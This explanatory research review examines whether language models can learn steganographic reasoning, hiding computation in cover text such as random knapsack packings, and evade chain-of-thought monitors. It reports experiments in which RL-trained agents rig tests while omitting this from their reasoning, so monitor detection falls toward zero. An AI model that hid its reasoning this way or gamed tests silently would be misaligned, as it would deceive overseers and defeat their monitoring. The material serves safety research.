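Schulz and colleagues compared steganographic reasoning, in which the model must both compute values and hide them in its answer, with two easier conditions. In the messaging condition, the prompt lists the values, so the model only has to hide them. In the encoded reasoning condition, the model has to compute the values, but it writes them as a line of arbitrary code words and doesn't have to answer another request or make the text look innocent.

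The researchers switched off the models' private thinking and asked for the hidden work in the visible answer, because a failure in the chain of thought might only have reflected how little control models have over it. The experiments therefore tested whether a model can learn the skill at all. A model that has learned it might still be unable to use it in its private reasoning.

Most of the results measure encoding accuracy, the share of the hidden values that the researchers can recover from the answer. A model could score well by working out the values silently and then copying them into the formatting, which would be messaging rather than hidden computation. So Schulz and colleagues also measured how often each model found the final value with no written working. If a model finds it more often when it hides its working in the answer, the hidden notes are probably helping.

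### Prompting frontier models

The researchers first gave eight frontier models a description of the task and two worked examples. Several models could hide a given list of numbers accurately without arousing suspicion. With one scheme, Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 87% encoding accuracy and an average suspicion score of 1.2. When the models also had to compute the numbers, essentially none could hide them accurately without arousing suspicion. Usually the first few values were right and the rest were no better than guesses, as if the model had silently computed a few steps and then failed to continue.

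In the shell game, no model did better with hidden reasoning than with no written working. More examples didn't improve the hidden reasoning of GPT-5.5, the strongest model in these tests. But it could send hidden messages from the description alone, and its encoded reasoning improved as the number of examples rose from zero to five.

These results conflict with a 2025 report by Zolkowski and colleagues, who found that GPT-4.5 did slightly better on a similar task when told to hide its reasoning (about 75.6% against 72.1%). OpenAI has since retired GPT-4.5, so Schulz and colleagues repeated the test on seven models of similar ability and found a gain in two of them. But the instructions for hiding the reasoning also explained the secret task more fully than the comparison prompt did. With the same explanation in both prompts, one of the two hiding schemes gave no significant gain in any model,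 and the other raised scores by between four and five points in the same two models.

Even those gains didn't come from hidden notes. When the researchers decoded the answers, they recovered fewer of the secret values than they would have by guessing. Schulz and colleagues think that trying to encode something in each sentence may have made the models work through the task step by step. They haven't tested this, but the old result is no longer good evidence that prompted models can reason steganographically.

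### Training with rewards and with examples

Prompting can only draw out what a model can already nearly do, so Schulz and colleagues also used reinforcement learning (RL). They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on five-step sequences of keeping or flipping a value, and described the encoding scheme in the prompt. Apart from a small bonus for correct layout, the reward was the encoding accuracy multiplied by 1 − 0.1(s − 1), where s is the monitor's suspicion score. A perfectly encoded answer earned the full reward if the monitor rated it entirely innocent (s = 1) and a tenth of that if the monitor rated it blatant (s = 10).

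The model learned encoded reasoning almost immediately and messaging within about 100 training steps. Its steganographic reasoning had reached only 69% encoding accuracy after 760 steps, about what a model would average by getting the first two of five values right and guessing the other three. The model did roughly that, as its first value was always right and its accuracy was close to chance from the third value onwards. The monitor can't be the cause of the failure, because the messaging run had the same discount.

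The scheme the researchers picked may not have suited the model, so they let it design its own schemes, this time for ten-step sequences. Encoded reasoning reached 98% and messaging 99%, while steganographic reasoning stayed between 54% and 59%.

The model might also never have found the method by chance during RL. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) removes this problem by giving the model correct examples to imitate, so it is the most direct test of the scarcity hypothesis. Schulz and colleagues wrote programs that inserted a correct hidden computation into ordinary answers, and trained six models on the results. The table gives the number of training steps each model needed to reach 95% encoding accuracy or, for models that didn't reach it, the length of the run and the final accuracy.

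| Model | Running total: messaging | Running total: steganographic reasoning | Shell game: messaging | Shell game: steganographic reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | not in 1,400 (40%) |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1,000 | not in 10,000 (39%) | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | not in 21,000 (52%) | 1,900 | not in 19,000 (50%) |
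| Inkling | 1,000 | not in 2,000 (36%) | – | – |

Guessing would score 33% on the running total and 20% on the shell game. All the models learned encoded reasoning within 200 steps. When they learned steganographic reasoning, they needed 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as they did for messaging.

Each step used 16 demonstrations, so the Qwen model needed about 8,000 to learn messaging on the running total and about 163,000 to learn steganographic reasoning, counting repeats. By comparison, Nishimura-Gasparian's models improved their control over their chains of thought after 240 examples.

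The Qwen model's progress was also very uneven. It didn't get a single nine-value sequence entirely right until step 4,300, and it was still getting fewer than 10% of sequences right at around step 9,500. Within about 900 more steps it had passed 90%. Some of this suddenness comes from the strict scoring. If a model gets each value right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all nine right only 13% of the time (0.8^9). But we would also expect a long period of little progress followed by rapid improvement if the model had to build some new internal mechanism before it could learn much from the examples.

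These models learned encoded reasoning quickly, whereas Guo and colleagues found that models learned to reason in ciphers only slowly. But the tasks were very different. Guo's models had to write every word in cipher, while these models, like the ones Skaf and colleagues trained with RL, needed only a few substitutes. A model that can reason in a small code therefore may not be able to reason in other unfamiliar forms.

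Even 163,000 demonstrations are easy to produce when a program can generate them. artkpv argues that people are more likely to teach models steganographic reasoning than models are to invent it, particularly since anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model. A shortage of examples in the pretraining corpus would do little to stop someone who wanted to teach a model the skill. It would matter more if the danger were that models might learn it by accident.

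### A cover text full of arbitrary choices

One cover task, a knapsack puzzle, gave very different results. Each item has a weight and a value, and the aim is to pack the most valuable load that stays under a weight limit. The prompt told the model to try many random packings and report the best. Since the packings are supposed to be random, the model can record a secret value in some of its choices without making the answer look odd.

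With eight worked examples in the prompt, GPT-5.5 tracked a value through 24 steps this way and recorded every step correctly. It got the final value right 92% of the time, compared with 46% without written working. Guessing would score 50%. None of the other eight models managed it, and most lost track within the first few steps.

Training also worked far better here. Under RL, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model went from chance to 100% accuracy at encoding sequences of nine values in about twenty steps, while its average suspicion score fell from 3.3 to 1.2. With SFT on a running total, a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 99% after 50 steps, or about 800 demonstrations. Messaging was still easier, and the larger model had already mastered it by the first check, after 25 steps.

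These RL runs rewarded the model for each correct hidden value, which would never happen in real training. Schulz and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a reward that depended only on the final value and the monitor's score. The smaller model stayed near chance for all 40 steps. The larger one was getting every final value right by step 30, and its hidden intermediate values also became correct without direct reward.

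This is the most worrying result in the study, because developers routinely reward models for final answers. But the prompt still described the scheme, so the model didn't have to invent one. Its answers also looked more suspicious than in the earlier run. Their average score was 5.2 and had fallen only to about 4 by the end, while the researchers counted an answer as covert only at 3 or below. The score was still falling when training stopped, so a longer run might have produced a better disguise.

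Few people would ask a chatbot for 24 random packings, but Schulz and colleagues point out that AI agents' transcripts are full of similarly arbitrary choices, such as variable names in a program. A monitor that reads an agent's work for its meaning would have little reason to examine these choices.

### Testing whether a model uses its notes

Accurate encoding doesn't prove that a model reasons through its hidden notes, because the model may have worked the values out silently. To test whether the trained models used their notes, Schulz and colleagues took answers from them, changed one recorded value, and let the model continue from there.

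Suppose a coin is heads after five steps, but the altered note lists it as tails, and the next instruction is to flip it. A model that relies on its notes will record heads, while one that has been tracking the coin silently will record tails. The researchers repeated the test 20 times at each of nine positions for every trained model.

On the knapsack puzzle, the two models trained with RL carried the error into 84% and 71% of the later values, so they were mostly using their notes. In the Qwen model that had learned the running total through SFT, an error in the first value affected only 2.5% of the later ones, an error in the fourth affected 45%, and errors further along affected between 80% and 95%. The model could apparently recompute a short sum silently but needed its notes for a longer one.

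The switch came after about three or four steps, roughly where the unsuccessful models started guessing. This agreement between two separate measurements supports the idea that those models had been writing down calculations they had already done silently, and had never learned to read their notes.

Other models gave less clear results. On the running total, Nemotron-3-Super returned to the true value 43% of the time and followed the error 28% of the time. In the shell game, the models that learned the task well followed the error more often than they corrected it, but many of their later values matched neither the true sequence nor the altered one.

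The choice of secret task matters here too. A transformer can work out a running total without notes, because it can add many numbers in parallel. The shell game has no known shortcut like this. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, a model with a fixed number of layers can't follow the ball through an arbitrarily long series of moves without notes, so a model that succeeds on a long enough series must be using them. But this argument doesn't establish how long the series must be, and a capable model might manage the short series in these tests without notes.

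Schulz and colleagues call the evidence good but not conclusive. Altered notes are also unusual for a model trained only on correct ones. The test shows what the model does when its notes and its silent calculation disagree, but when they agree, it could be using either or both.

### Too few examples, or too much to do at once

Schulz and colleagues suspect that steganographic reasoning is hard because the model has to do too much in one forward pass. Messaging doesn't require it to decode or compute, and encoded reasoning doesn't require it to write cover text.

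The models' success at messaging and encoded reasoning fits both this hypothesis and scarcity. Hardly anyone writes in the codes these experiments used, but demonstrations made up for the shortage of examples. About 3,200 or fewer demonstrations were enough for encoded reasoning, and between about 5,000 and 34,000 were enough for messaging.

A shortage of examples is a weaker explanation for why the two skills are so much harder to learn together. The examples of steganographic reasoning were correct and plentiful, and the models could learn each skill separately. If missing examples were the whole problem, learning both together shouldn't have taken up to 20 times as long as learning messaging, or failed altogether.

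Scarcity explains the knapsack results even less well. People don't hide calculations in knapsack puzzles any more than in other kinds of writing, yet GPT-5.5 learned to do it from eight examples. The forward-pass hypothesis explains this easily. Choosing a random item takes no thought about the puzzle, so at that point the model only has to work on the secret task, which makes the problem much like encoded reasoning.

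The spacing of hidden values in the puzzle might also matter. Each packing takes a whole line, so the model produces many tokens between hidden values and could use them to prepare the next one. The values were much closer together in the RL and SFT tests on ordinary text. Spacing probably isn't the full explanation, because models also failed in the prompting tests on some schemes that used only one value per sentence. But the difference in spacing is a reason to be careful about attributing everything to the arbitrary choices.

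Some ways of hiding messages are also harder to learn than others, and scarcity doesn't obviously explain why. *StegoBench*, a 2026 benchmark, used SFT to teach models 18 ways of hiding messages in text. Schemes based on individual word choices worked best, and with two of them the models got at most about 3% of the hidden bits wrong. Schemes that required control over the text's structure or overall statistics were far less reliable. All 18 are presumably very rare in ordinary writing, so the differences more likely come from what each scheme requires. Larger models had no consistent advantage, which suggests that general ability isn't the main constraint when the model only has to hide a message.

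Scarcity may still be part of the explanation. Even 163,000 demonstrations are very few compared with all the ordinary text a model has read, and the Qwen model did eventually learn. Schulz and colleagues themselves suggest that SFT can eventually build the machinery for doing everything at once. If so, a pretraining corpus full of hidden reasoning might have built it too. On this view, models lack extensive practice, and a modest set of examples can't replace it.

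### Hidden computation that needed no examples

A useful comparison comes from research on filler tokens, which are meaningless tokens, such as a row of dots, that a model can place between a question and its answer. The dots record no reasoning, but producing or reading them gives the model extra forward passes in which to compute. Written text contains essentially no examples of people solving problems by writing dots, so if a shortage of examples were decisive, models shouldn't be able to use dots this way.

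Early models needed carefully chosen training examples to benefit from dots. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a tiny four-layer transformer to decide whether any three items in a list summed to zero. With dots, it learned the task perfectly, but only if its training included worked solutions that split the problem into independent parts. Solutions in which each step depended on the last, as in ordinary human reasoning, weren't enough. At the time, commercial models got no benefit from dots on common question-answering and mathematics tests.

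Much larger models now benefit from filler without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found that filler dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on systems of equations from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. The prompts included examples with dots, but nothing that showed how to use them. When the researchers transferred the model's internal state over the dots from one problem to a second, its answer to the second tended to shift towards the first problem's answer. This is good evidence that the model was doing computation relevant to the problem over the dots.

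In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tried to train Qwen3-235B to benefit more from filler, but neither SFT nor RL produced a gain that lasted into testing. This fits limited capacity better than a shortage of examples, because large models acquired this form of hidden computation without demonstrations, while training failed to strengthen it in a model that had little of it.

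Filler also seems to help a model do two things at once. Baherwani and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.5 to multiply two numbers but withhold the answer if it was odd, so the model had to check whether the answer was odd before writing it. With filler, it correctly withheld odd answers 44.5% of the time, up from 33.5%, without becoming less accurate at multiplication. Filler brought no significant gain when the conditions were more complicated. The researchers caution that extra computation may not explain all the benefits of filler, since Qwen3-235B still benefited on one multiplication test when the filler tokens couldn't use information from the question.

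However, filler can't replace steganographic reasoning. Pfau and colleagues explain that dots help only with problems a model can split into parts and work on in parallel. For a long chain of dependent steps, the model still has to write down intermediate results, and it can conceal them only by hiding them in the text.

Researchers could test the forward-pass hypothesis more directly by varying how much thought the cover text requires while keeping the secret task and the encoding scheme the same. If capacity is the main limit, learning should slow steadily as the cover text requires more thought.

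### What larger models might learn

Schulz and colleagues present their results as an estimate of the most that current models can learn, because the conditions were unusually favourable. They told the models what to do, rewarded them for each hidden value in most of the RL runs, and used secret tasks far simpler than planning an act of sabotage. But two features of the study could have made the models look less capable than they are.

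One is the choice of encoding schemes. The knapsack scheme was much easier than the others, so there may be an equally easy scheme that works in any text and that nobody in the study thought of. The runs in which the model designed its own scheme partly protect against this, though a 35-billion-parameter model may not be good at designing schemes.

The more serious limitation is that the researchers tested frontier models only by prompting, the weakest of their three methods. They used RL on small and medium-sized models and SFT mostly on small ones, because they couldn't afford larger runs. On the knapsack puzzle, GPT-5.5 succeeded where eight other models failed, and the larger Qwen model learned from final answers alone when the smaller one couldn't. Size didn't always help. Inkling, with 975 billion parameters, had learned nothing on the running total when its run ended, but that was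 after only 2,000 steps, and the Qwen model needed 10,200 for the same task.

GPT-6 Astra would be an obvious model for testing the forward-pass hypothesis, because UK AISI estimates that it can do far more mathematics without written working than GPT-5.6 Sol. Only OpenAI can train Astra this way, and Schulz and colleagues have asked safety teams at frontier labs to run such tests on their own models.

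## Whether reinforcement learning can find hidden reasoning without examples

Schulz and colleagues usually told their models which scheme to use, but a model in ordinary training isn't given one. To hide its reasoning, it would have to find a method on its own while being rewarded for something else, and use that method at least once before reinforcement learning (RL) could strengthen the behaviour.

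### The missing first success

Developers often train reasoning models with a method called GRPO. The model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and the algorithm scores them. It then makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If one attempt in 16 receives a reward of 1 and the rest receive 0, the average is about 0.06, so the algorithm strongly reinforces the successful attempt. If all 16 fail, every attempt scores exactly the average, and the algorithm reinforces none of them. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) describes this as a fundamental limitation of the approach.

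If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a group of K attempts contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. For K = 16, that is about 15% when p = 0.01, but only 0.16% when p = 0.0001. On average, the first success would take about seven groups in the easier case and about 625 in the harder one. When successes are rare, the formula is close to K × p, so larger groups help only in proportion to their size, as *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) points out.

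These values of p are only illustrations, since nobody knows how often a model hides its reasoning by chance. Even in the harder case, where p = 0.0001, reinforcement learning might still find the behaviour. A training step with 16 attempts at each of 48 problems has 768 attempts in total, so the behaviour would appear about once every 13 steps.

But p can also fall during training. *F-GRPO* (2026) explains that when a group contains some correct attempts, the update can lower the probability of other correct attempts that the model didn't sample. A model that already earns reward by reasoning plainly may therefore become less likely to try anything else.

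A model's existing habits can determine whether reinforcement learning finds a rewarded behaviour. In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026) had a model play a game in which it pressed three coloured buttons in a row. Only one of the 18 possible sequences earned a reward. Before training, the model strongly favoured two of the 18. When one of those two was correct, training with groups of 16 attempts raised the model's success rate from 60% to 100% within eight updates. When the correct sequence was red-red-green, even groups of 256 attempts contained no successes, and the model learned nothing. If the buttons were pressed at random, the chance of 256 failures in a row would be about one in two million.

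The two runs differed in group size as well as sequence, so they aren't a controlled comparison, but the larger groups should have made success more likely. The scarcity hypothesis is a similar claim about hidden reasoning, that RL may be unable to find even a simple method if pretraining has left the model with almost no tendency to try it.

### Partial rewards and easier problems

One remedy is to reward partial progress, but this can fail too. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to find its way through a network with ten long branches. The model never succeeded at first, and neither ordinary RL nor three more elaborate methods changed that. Two of those three methods score each step by how often attempts that continue from it succeed, so if no attempt succeeds, every step gets the same score.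 Using stronger models to judge the steps produced more varied scores, but the trained model still didn't learn the task.

The model did learn when the researchers mixed in easier networks with five branches of medium length. Easier networks helped only if they required the same skill as the harder ones. When the easier networks had only two branches, for example, the model learned to check two branches and then answer, which doesn't work when there are ten.

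Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, had more success with partial rewards. They invented a programming language for puzzles about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry, so the pretraining corpus could not have contained any programs in it. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each, and RL that rewarded only complete solutions did not improve it. The researchers then rewarded the model for each test its program passed, and later switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate jumped to nearly 100%.

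This is good evidence against the strongest version of the scarcity hypothesis, in which RL can never go beyond what the corpus has taught. It also makes short experiments less reassuring, because a model can appear to learn nothing for hundreds of steps before it suddenly improves. However, on a harder family of puzzles, the same partial rewards never led to a complete solution. The prompt also explained the language's rules, and the researchers knew what partial success looked like. Nobody training an ordinary model would deliberately reward it for partly hiding a calculation, though a badly designed penalty could do so by accident.

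Larger models may also start with a higher p. When Schulz and colleagues rewarded only the final result, their larger model learned to use the scheme in its prompt and the smaller one didn't. But larger models also face harder tasks, so they don't avoid the problem entirely. *POPE* (2026) notes that when every attempt at a problem fails, bigger batches and longer training don't help by themselves.

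### Banned words in small models

Skaf and colleagues tested whether models could learn through RL to encode their reasoning without being shown how. They used small models, with 3 billion parameters in two tasks and 7 billion in the third. The basic reward was r = r_task − p_CoT, where r_task is the score for a correct answer and p_CoT is a penalty for forbidden strings in the chain of thought. The monitor was a program that searched for those strings.

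This penalty gave the models partial reward for avoiding some of the forbidden strings. In the coin task, the penalty was 1 − e^(−0.075n), where n is roughly the number of forbidden strings, so a chain of thought with 20 of them lost 0.78 points and one with ten lost 0.53. The model could therefore increase its reward by replacing a few words at a time, without having to find a complete code at once. The surrounding text stayed in plain English, which presumably made it easier for the model to understand its own substitutes.

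In the arithmetic task, the model had to multiply two numbers. When the researchers banned the asterisk, it wrote "times" instead. When they banned "times" and several other words, it switched to a typesetting command for a multiplication dot. They then banned around 70 symbols and synonyms, and it used a Unicode character that looks almost identical to an asterisk.

Skaf and colleagues conclude that models prefer substitutes close in meaning to what they replace, where such substitutes exist. Human writing often uses "times" and the asterisk to mean the same thing, so the pretrained model already had some tendency to swap them, and RL only had to strengthen it. The model therefore had plenty of relevant examples for this task, though none showed concealment.

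The coin task had no such ready substitutes. With "Heads", "Tails" and their abbreviations banned, the model settled on "R" and "L" in one run, and "S" and "D" or "P" and "D" in others. Pretraining may still have helped a little, since R and L are a familiar pair of opposites, but people don't normally use these letters for the sides of a coin.

In the main coin experiment, only one of three runs succeeded, even though the researchers had encouraged exploration by keeping the model's attempts varied, letting it practise the task before the penalties began, and introducing the banned strings in stages. Two further tests suggest that finding a code was the main obstacle. The model learned faster and more reliably when the prompt told it to write "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. It also learned faster when the researchers added ready-made successful examples to the training batches, and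 the benefit grew as they raised the share of these examples from zero to 10%.

The scarcity hypothesis predicts this pattern. Skaf and colleagues call the evidence weak but promising, and three runs are too few to estimate a success rate. The effect isn't limited to codes. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) put worked examples in the prompts early in training and gradually withdrew them, which improved results on five reasoning tasks unrelated to concealment.

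Even a minor formatting instruction can accidentally hint at a way past a monitor. In an early prompt for another experiment, Skaf and colleagues told the model to give its final answer in lower case, meaning only to standardise the answers. The model began to write characters' names in lower case too, which got them past the monitor's search for capitalised names. The researchers removed the instruction from later prompts.

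The coin model needed its new letters to reach the answer. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 55–56% when the researchers forced the first letter. It stayed at 98% when they inserted only the label "Flip 1:", so the interruption itself did not cause the drop.

### Names that training never penalised

In the third task, the model had to say what characters in a story knew or believed, and it was penalised for writing certain characters' names in its chain of thought. The researchers added the task score and the penalty together in preliminary work, but the model wrote random words that weren't names and didn't attempt the question. The researchers therefore used a formula that gave a high reward only if the model both answered well and avoided the names.

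The model began to replace names with substitutes such as initials, nicknames, general nouns and Chinese characters. It did the same in test stories with names it had not seen in training. These replacements appeared almost as soon as the penalties began, so the model had learned to avoid names in general, not just to use set substitutes for particular names. It never stopped using names completely. Its use of them fell steeply and then settled at an intermediate level, while its accuracy dropped for a time and then returned to roughly its original level.

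I find this result less convincing as evidence of encoded reasoning than the coin result. The researchers ran the test with inserted values only on the coin task, and the 7-billion-parameter model could already answer many of the story questions before training. Some of its replacements also look more like confusion than a code. In one sample, the model treated a name in the question as a typo and reasoned about a different character.

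The three tasks suggest that a scarcity of examples slowed the discovery of codes but did not prevent it. Models quickly found substitutes that were common in human writing. They had more trouble finding arbitrary ones, though one coin run succeeded without a hint. These codes only had to get past a search for fixed strings. Penalties from a language model that reads for meaning would be much harder to avoid.

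With steganographic reasoning, a model would also be rewarded less often for partial progress. The coin model can replace one "Heads" with "R" to reduce its penalty and still read the rest of its calculation, but a model that hides only half its scratchpad may get no reward. The coin model's success is therefore weak evidence of how long RL would take to find a complete disguise.

### Drift without a monitor

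Reasoning can also become harder to read when nobody penalises it. Ordinary RL for reasoning models rewards the final answer, so the wording of the chain of thought can change as long as the answers don't get worse. Sullivan and Koller (2026) call this process language drift in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*. They measure it by how unlikely a model is to produce what people would write, and prove that RL on answers puts no upper limit on it. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does limit drift, because it keeps training the model on a fixed set of examples.

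The proof shows only that unlimited drift is possible. RL also tends to find solutions close to the starting model, which works against drift. Sullivan and Koller suggest that how far the language drifts depends on the task. If the model can already nearly do the task, RL brings out existing behaviour and changes the language little. The language may change along with the method when the model has to discover something new.

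To test this, they trained three small models on school mathematics problems, using RL in some runs and SFT on human-style solutions in others. They then cut off each chain of thought at various points and asked other language models to guess the final answer without seeing the question. They judged the reasoning to be more legible when the answer was easier to guess.

Two of the models, Llama and Gemma, had solved very few problems at the start, and their reasoning was less legible after RL than after SFT. This remained true when the researchers compared versions with similar accuracy. The third model, Qwen, showed almost no difference. About two-thirds of its improvement under RL came from learning to stop after giving an answer instead of inventing further questions. It had little new to discover, so the result fits the hypothesis.

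The evidence is thin, since it comes from three models of at most 1.5 billion parameters and a single set of problems. The comparison with SFT may also exaggerate the drift, because SFT teaches a model to write tidy solutions like those other models have probably seen many times. Some of the gap could therefore come from SFT making reasoning clearer rather than RL making it more obscure.

In the same experiments, Llama and Gemma models trained in separate RL runs were worse at following each other's reasoning than models trained in separate SFT runs. The RL runs seem to have changed the models' reasoning in different ways. If this also happens in large models, a developer couldn't rely on a closely related model to interpret another model's chain of thought.

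Larger models do produce strange text. Sullivan and Koller reproduce an illegible fragment of GPT-5's reasoning that consists mostly of garbled or unfinished lines and includes the words "Ear illusions". A comment on the forum post *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought* quotes OpenAI's o3 writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The commenter doubts that such phrases are more efficient than English, since they repeat the same word, and suggests that o3's style drifted because nothing in training kept it stable. If this guess is right, odd text need not contain any hidden calculation.

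Some changes in style have a clearer cause, such as a reward for shorter reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026), models trained with this reward dropped full sentences and wrote notes such as "cosine even, sine odd", which a mathematician could still follow. The models largely returned to ordinary prose when training went back to rewarding accuracy, so this kind of drift is at least partly reversible.

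Monitors can also lose accuracy when a model earns reward only for doing its task. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) found that accuracy dropped sharply under this kind of reward in two of three training environments, and dropped further when the model also earned reward for satisfying a monitor.

Drift matters to the scarcity hypothesis because it needs no examples. In a 2018 experiment by Mordatch and Abbeel, cited by Sullivan and Koller, simple agents with no language training invented a structured code because it helped them reach shared goals. RL can therefore produce forms of communication that nobody demonstrated. But those agents had only a small set of symbols to choose from, and nothing required their messages to look like ordinary prose.

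A drifting model's reasoning may become encoded, but rewarding correct answers does not train the model to disguise that reasoning as ordinary prose, so a developer can still see that something has changed.

Developers may then be tempted to train the strangeness away. DeepSeek did something like this after its R1-Zero model began mixing English and Chinese in its reasoning. A reward for keeping to one language made the text easier to read but lowered performance somewhat. Sullivan and Koller link this drop to their theorem that any limit on drift also limits the reward a model can reach.

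The theorem doesn't establish that making reasoning readable must make answers less accurate, because its measure of distance from human language covers answers as well as reasoning. People sometimes give wrong answers, so a model that never does counts as infinitely far from human language, even if it reasons in perfect English. The more immediate risk in rewarding readable text is that a model can earn the reward by writing normal-looking prose, even if that prose doesn't describe how it reached its answer.

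## Reinforcement learning against a monitor: when models stop saying what they do

A model trained against a monitor can leave out the revealing thought, which is easier than inventing a code. Human writing is full of omission, so the scarcity hypothesis gives no reason to expect reinforcement learning (RL) to have trouble teaching models to do this. Experiments confirm that RL can teach it without trouble, at least for misbehaviour simple enough that a model doesn't need to plan it in writing.

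### Two ways to earn the same reward

Suppose a programming agent earns a reward of 1 if its code passes the tests and a monitor finds nothing suspicious in its chain of thought, and 0 otherwise. If it rigs the tests and writes about doing so, it gets 0. It can get 1 by fixing the code, which is what the developers want, or by rigging the tests without mentioning it.

RL favours fixing the code honestly or rigging the tests silently, depending on which succeeds more often. If honest attempts succeed 20% of the time and silent rigging succeeds 90% of the time, rigging earns 4.5 times as much reward on average. On easier problems, where honest attempts nearly always succeed, the monitor's penalty might make the agent more honest.

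Models can also easily discover silence during training, because they often leave things out of their reasoning anyway, whereas a hidden scratchpad may never appear by chance. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a training run in which the model left 11.2% of its hacks unmentioned at the start. If all 16 attempts in a group contained hacks, and each had an independent 11.2% chance of leaving them unmentioned, the group would include at least one unmentioned hack 85% of the time (1 − 0.888^16). A behaviour that appears once in 10,000 attempts would almost never appear in such a group.

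### Training against a monitor at OpenAI

Baker and colleagues were the first to demonstrate the effect in an experiment. Their monitor, GPT-4o, initially worked well even though it was weaker than the model it was watching. They measured it on two hacks that had spread to nearly all of the frontier model's training tasks: quitting the program before all the tests had run, and raising an error that made the testing software skip them. From actions and outputs alone, the monitor caught 40% of cases of the first hack and 80% of the second. When it also read the chain of thought, it caught 93% and 97%. The overall figures of 60% and 95% come from these results.

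If a monitor can spot nearly every hack, developers might want to train models by penalising whatever it flags. To find out what would happen, Baker and colleagues trained a less advanced model on programming tasks where it could edit the tests but was instructed not to. They counted an attempt as cheating if the code passed all the tests but failed once they undid the model's changes to the tests. This measure didn't depend on the monitor, which in this experiment read only the chain of thought.

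An agent that earned reward only for passing the tests cheated more as training went on. It was open about this, and by halfway through training the monitor caught almost every case.

A second agent had to pass the tests without triggering the monitor. Early in training, it produced more genuine solutions than the first agent and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through, its cheating began to rise quickly, and the monitor's detection rate eventually fell to nearly zero. In a typical chain of thought from this stage, the agent considered a few fixes and some files to check, then changed a test so that it would always pass.

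The penalty partly worked. Throughout training, the second agent solved more problems honestly than the first, and it cheated less overall. But a developer without a separate measure of cheating would not have noticed the cheating that remained, whereas the first agent's cheating was easy to see, so it could be corrected.

Baker and colleagues also tried using the monitor as a filter, without training the agent on its verdicts. They sampled up to 32 solutions to each problem and kept the first one that the monitor accepted. Filtering kept the rate of accepted cheating low for the agent that had never trained against the monitor, but midway through training, that agent often produced no solution that the monitor accepted in 32 tries. The filter made almost no difference for the agent that had trained against the monitor, because the monitor already missed its cheating.

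A filter doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't teach the model to be silent. Other uses of a monitor are harder to classify. OpenAI's staff used theirs to find and fix flaws in training tasks. This removes the hacks the monitor detects, while the others still earn reward. Baker and colleagues point out that this could gradually favour hacks the monitor can't detect, though they had found no evidence of it.

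Omission also appears in mathematics tasks. In an experiment in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, the scoring program accepted any negative number as a correct answer. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, trained to satisfy both this program and a monitor, learned to write working that looked genuine and then exploit the flaw by answering with a negative number.

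### Pressure on reasoning in a Google training run

Google analysed a small earlier training run, which didn't contribute to any production model, to estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's chain of thought. According to the passage Cheng quotes, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

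If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. By this rough calculation, silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen from about 89 to 80. Anyone judging by open mentions would have thought hacking had fallen by about a tenth, when it had risen by about a quarter. Counting suspicious words would have suggested a much larger fall. That count can fall further because a model may still mention a hack but discuss it only briefly.

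Google also examined a comparable run in which the reward didn't depend on the model's thoughts, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The decline therefore probably came from the pressure on the reasoning rather than from ordinary training. The effect was weaker than in OpenAI's experiment, since the model under pressure still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks.

### What a low monitor score can mean

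If H is the share of attempts that contain a hack and R is the share of those hacks that the monitor catches, the monitor flags H × R of all attempts, ignoring false alarms. Suppose an agent hacks in 40% of attempts and the monitor catches 95% of the hacks, so it flags 38% of attempts. After some training, it flags only 4%. The agent may now hack in only about 4% of attempts and still write about it, or it may still hack in 40% and reveal only a tenth of those hacks. The monitor's flag rate is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires a separate check on behaviour.

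Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, produced both outcomes from identical settings. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on short programming problems, each with one visible test. The model could pass this test with code that returned the expected answer without solving the problem. Further tests, which did not affect the reward, detected such code.

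Their main monitors checked how early the model settled on an answer, rather than looking for suspicious words. They cut the chain of thought short, made the model answer immediately, and measured how often this early answer matched its final one. A model that simply returns the expected answer can settle on it from the first line, while a model that is solving the problem usually has to work through it first. RL then penalised attempts that settled on an answer earlier than average. One version of the monitor checked five points in the chain of thought, and the other checked a single point a quarter of the way through. Zhou and Tao trained three models against each version, changing only the random seed.

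| Penalty for settling early | Median monitor score at the end | Attempts that passed only the visible test |
|---|---|---|
| None (one run) | 1 | 98.4% |
| Checked at five points | 0 in all three runs | 15.6%, 88.3%, 93.8% |
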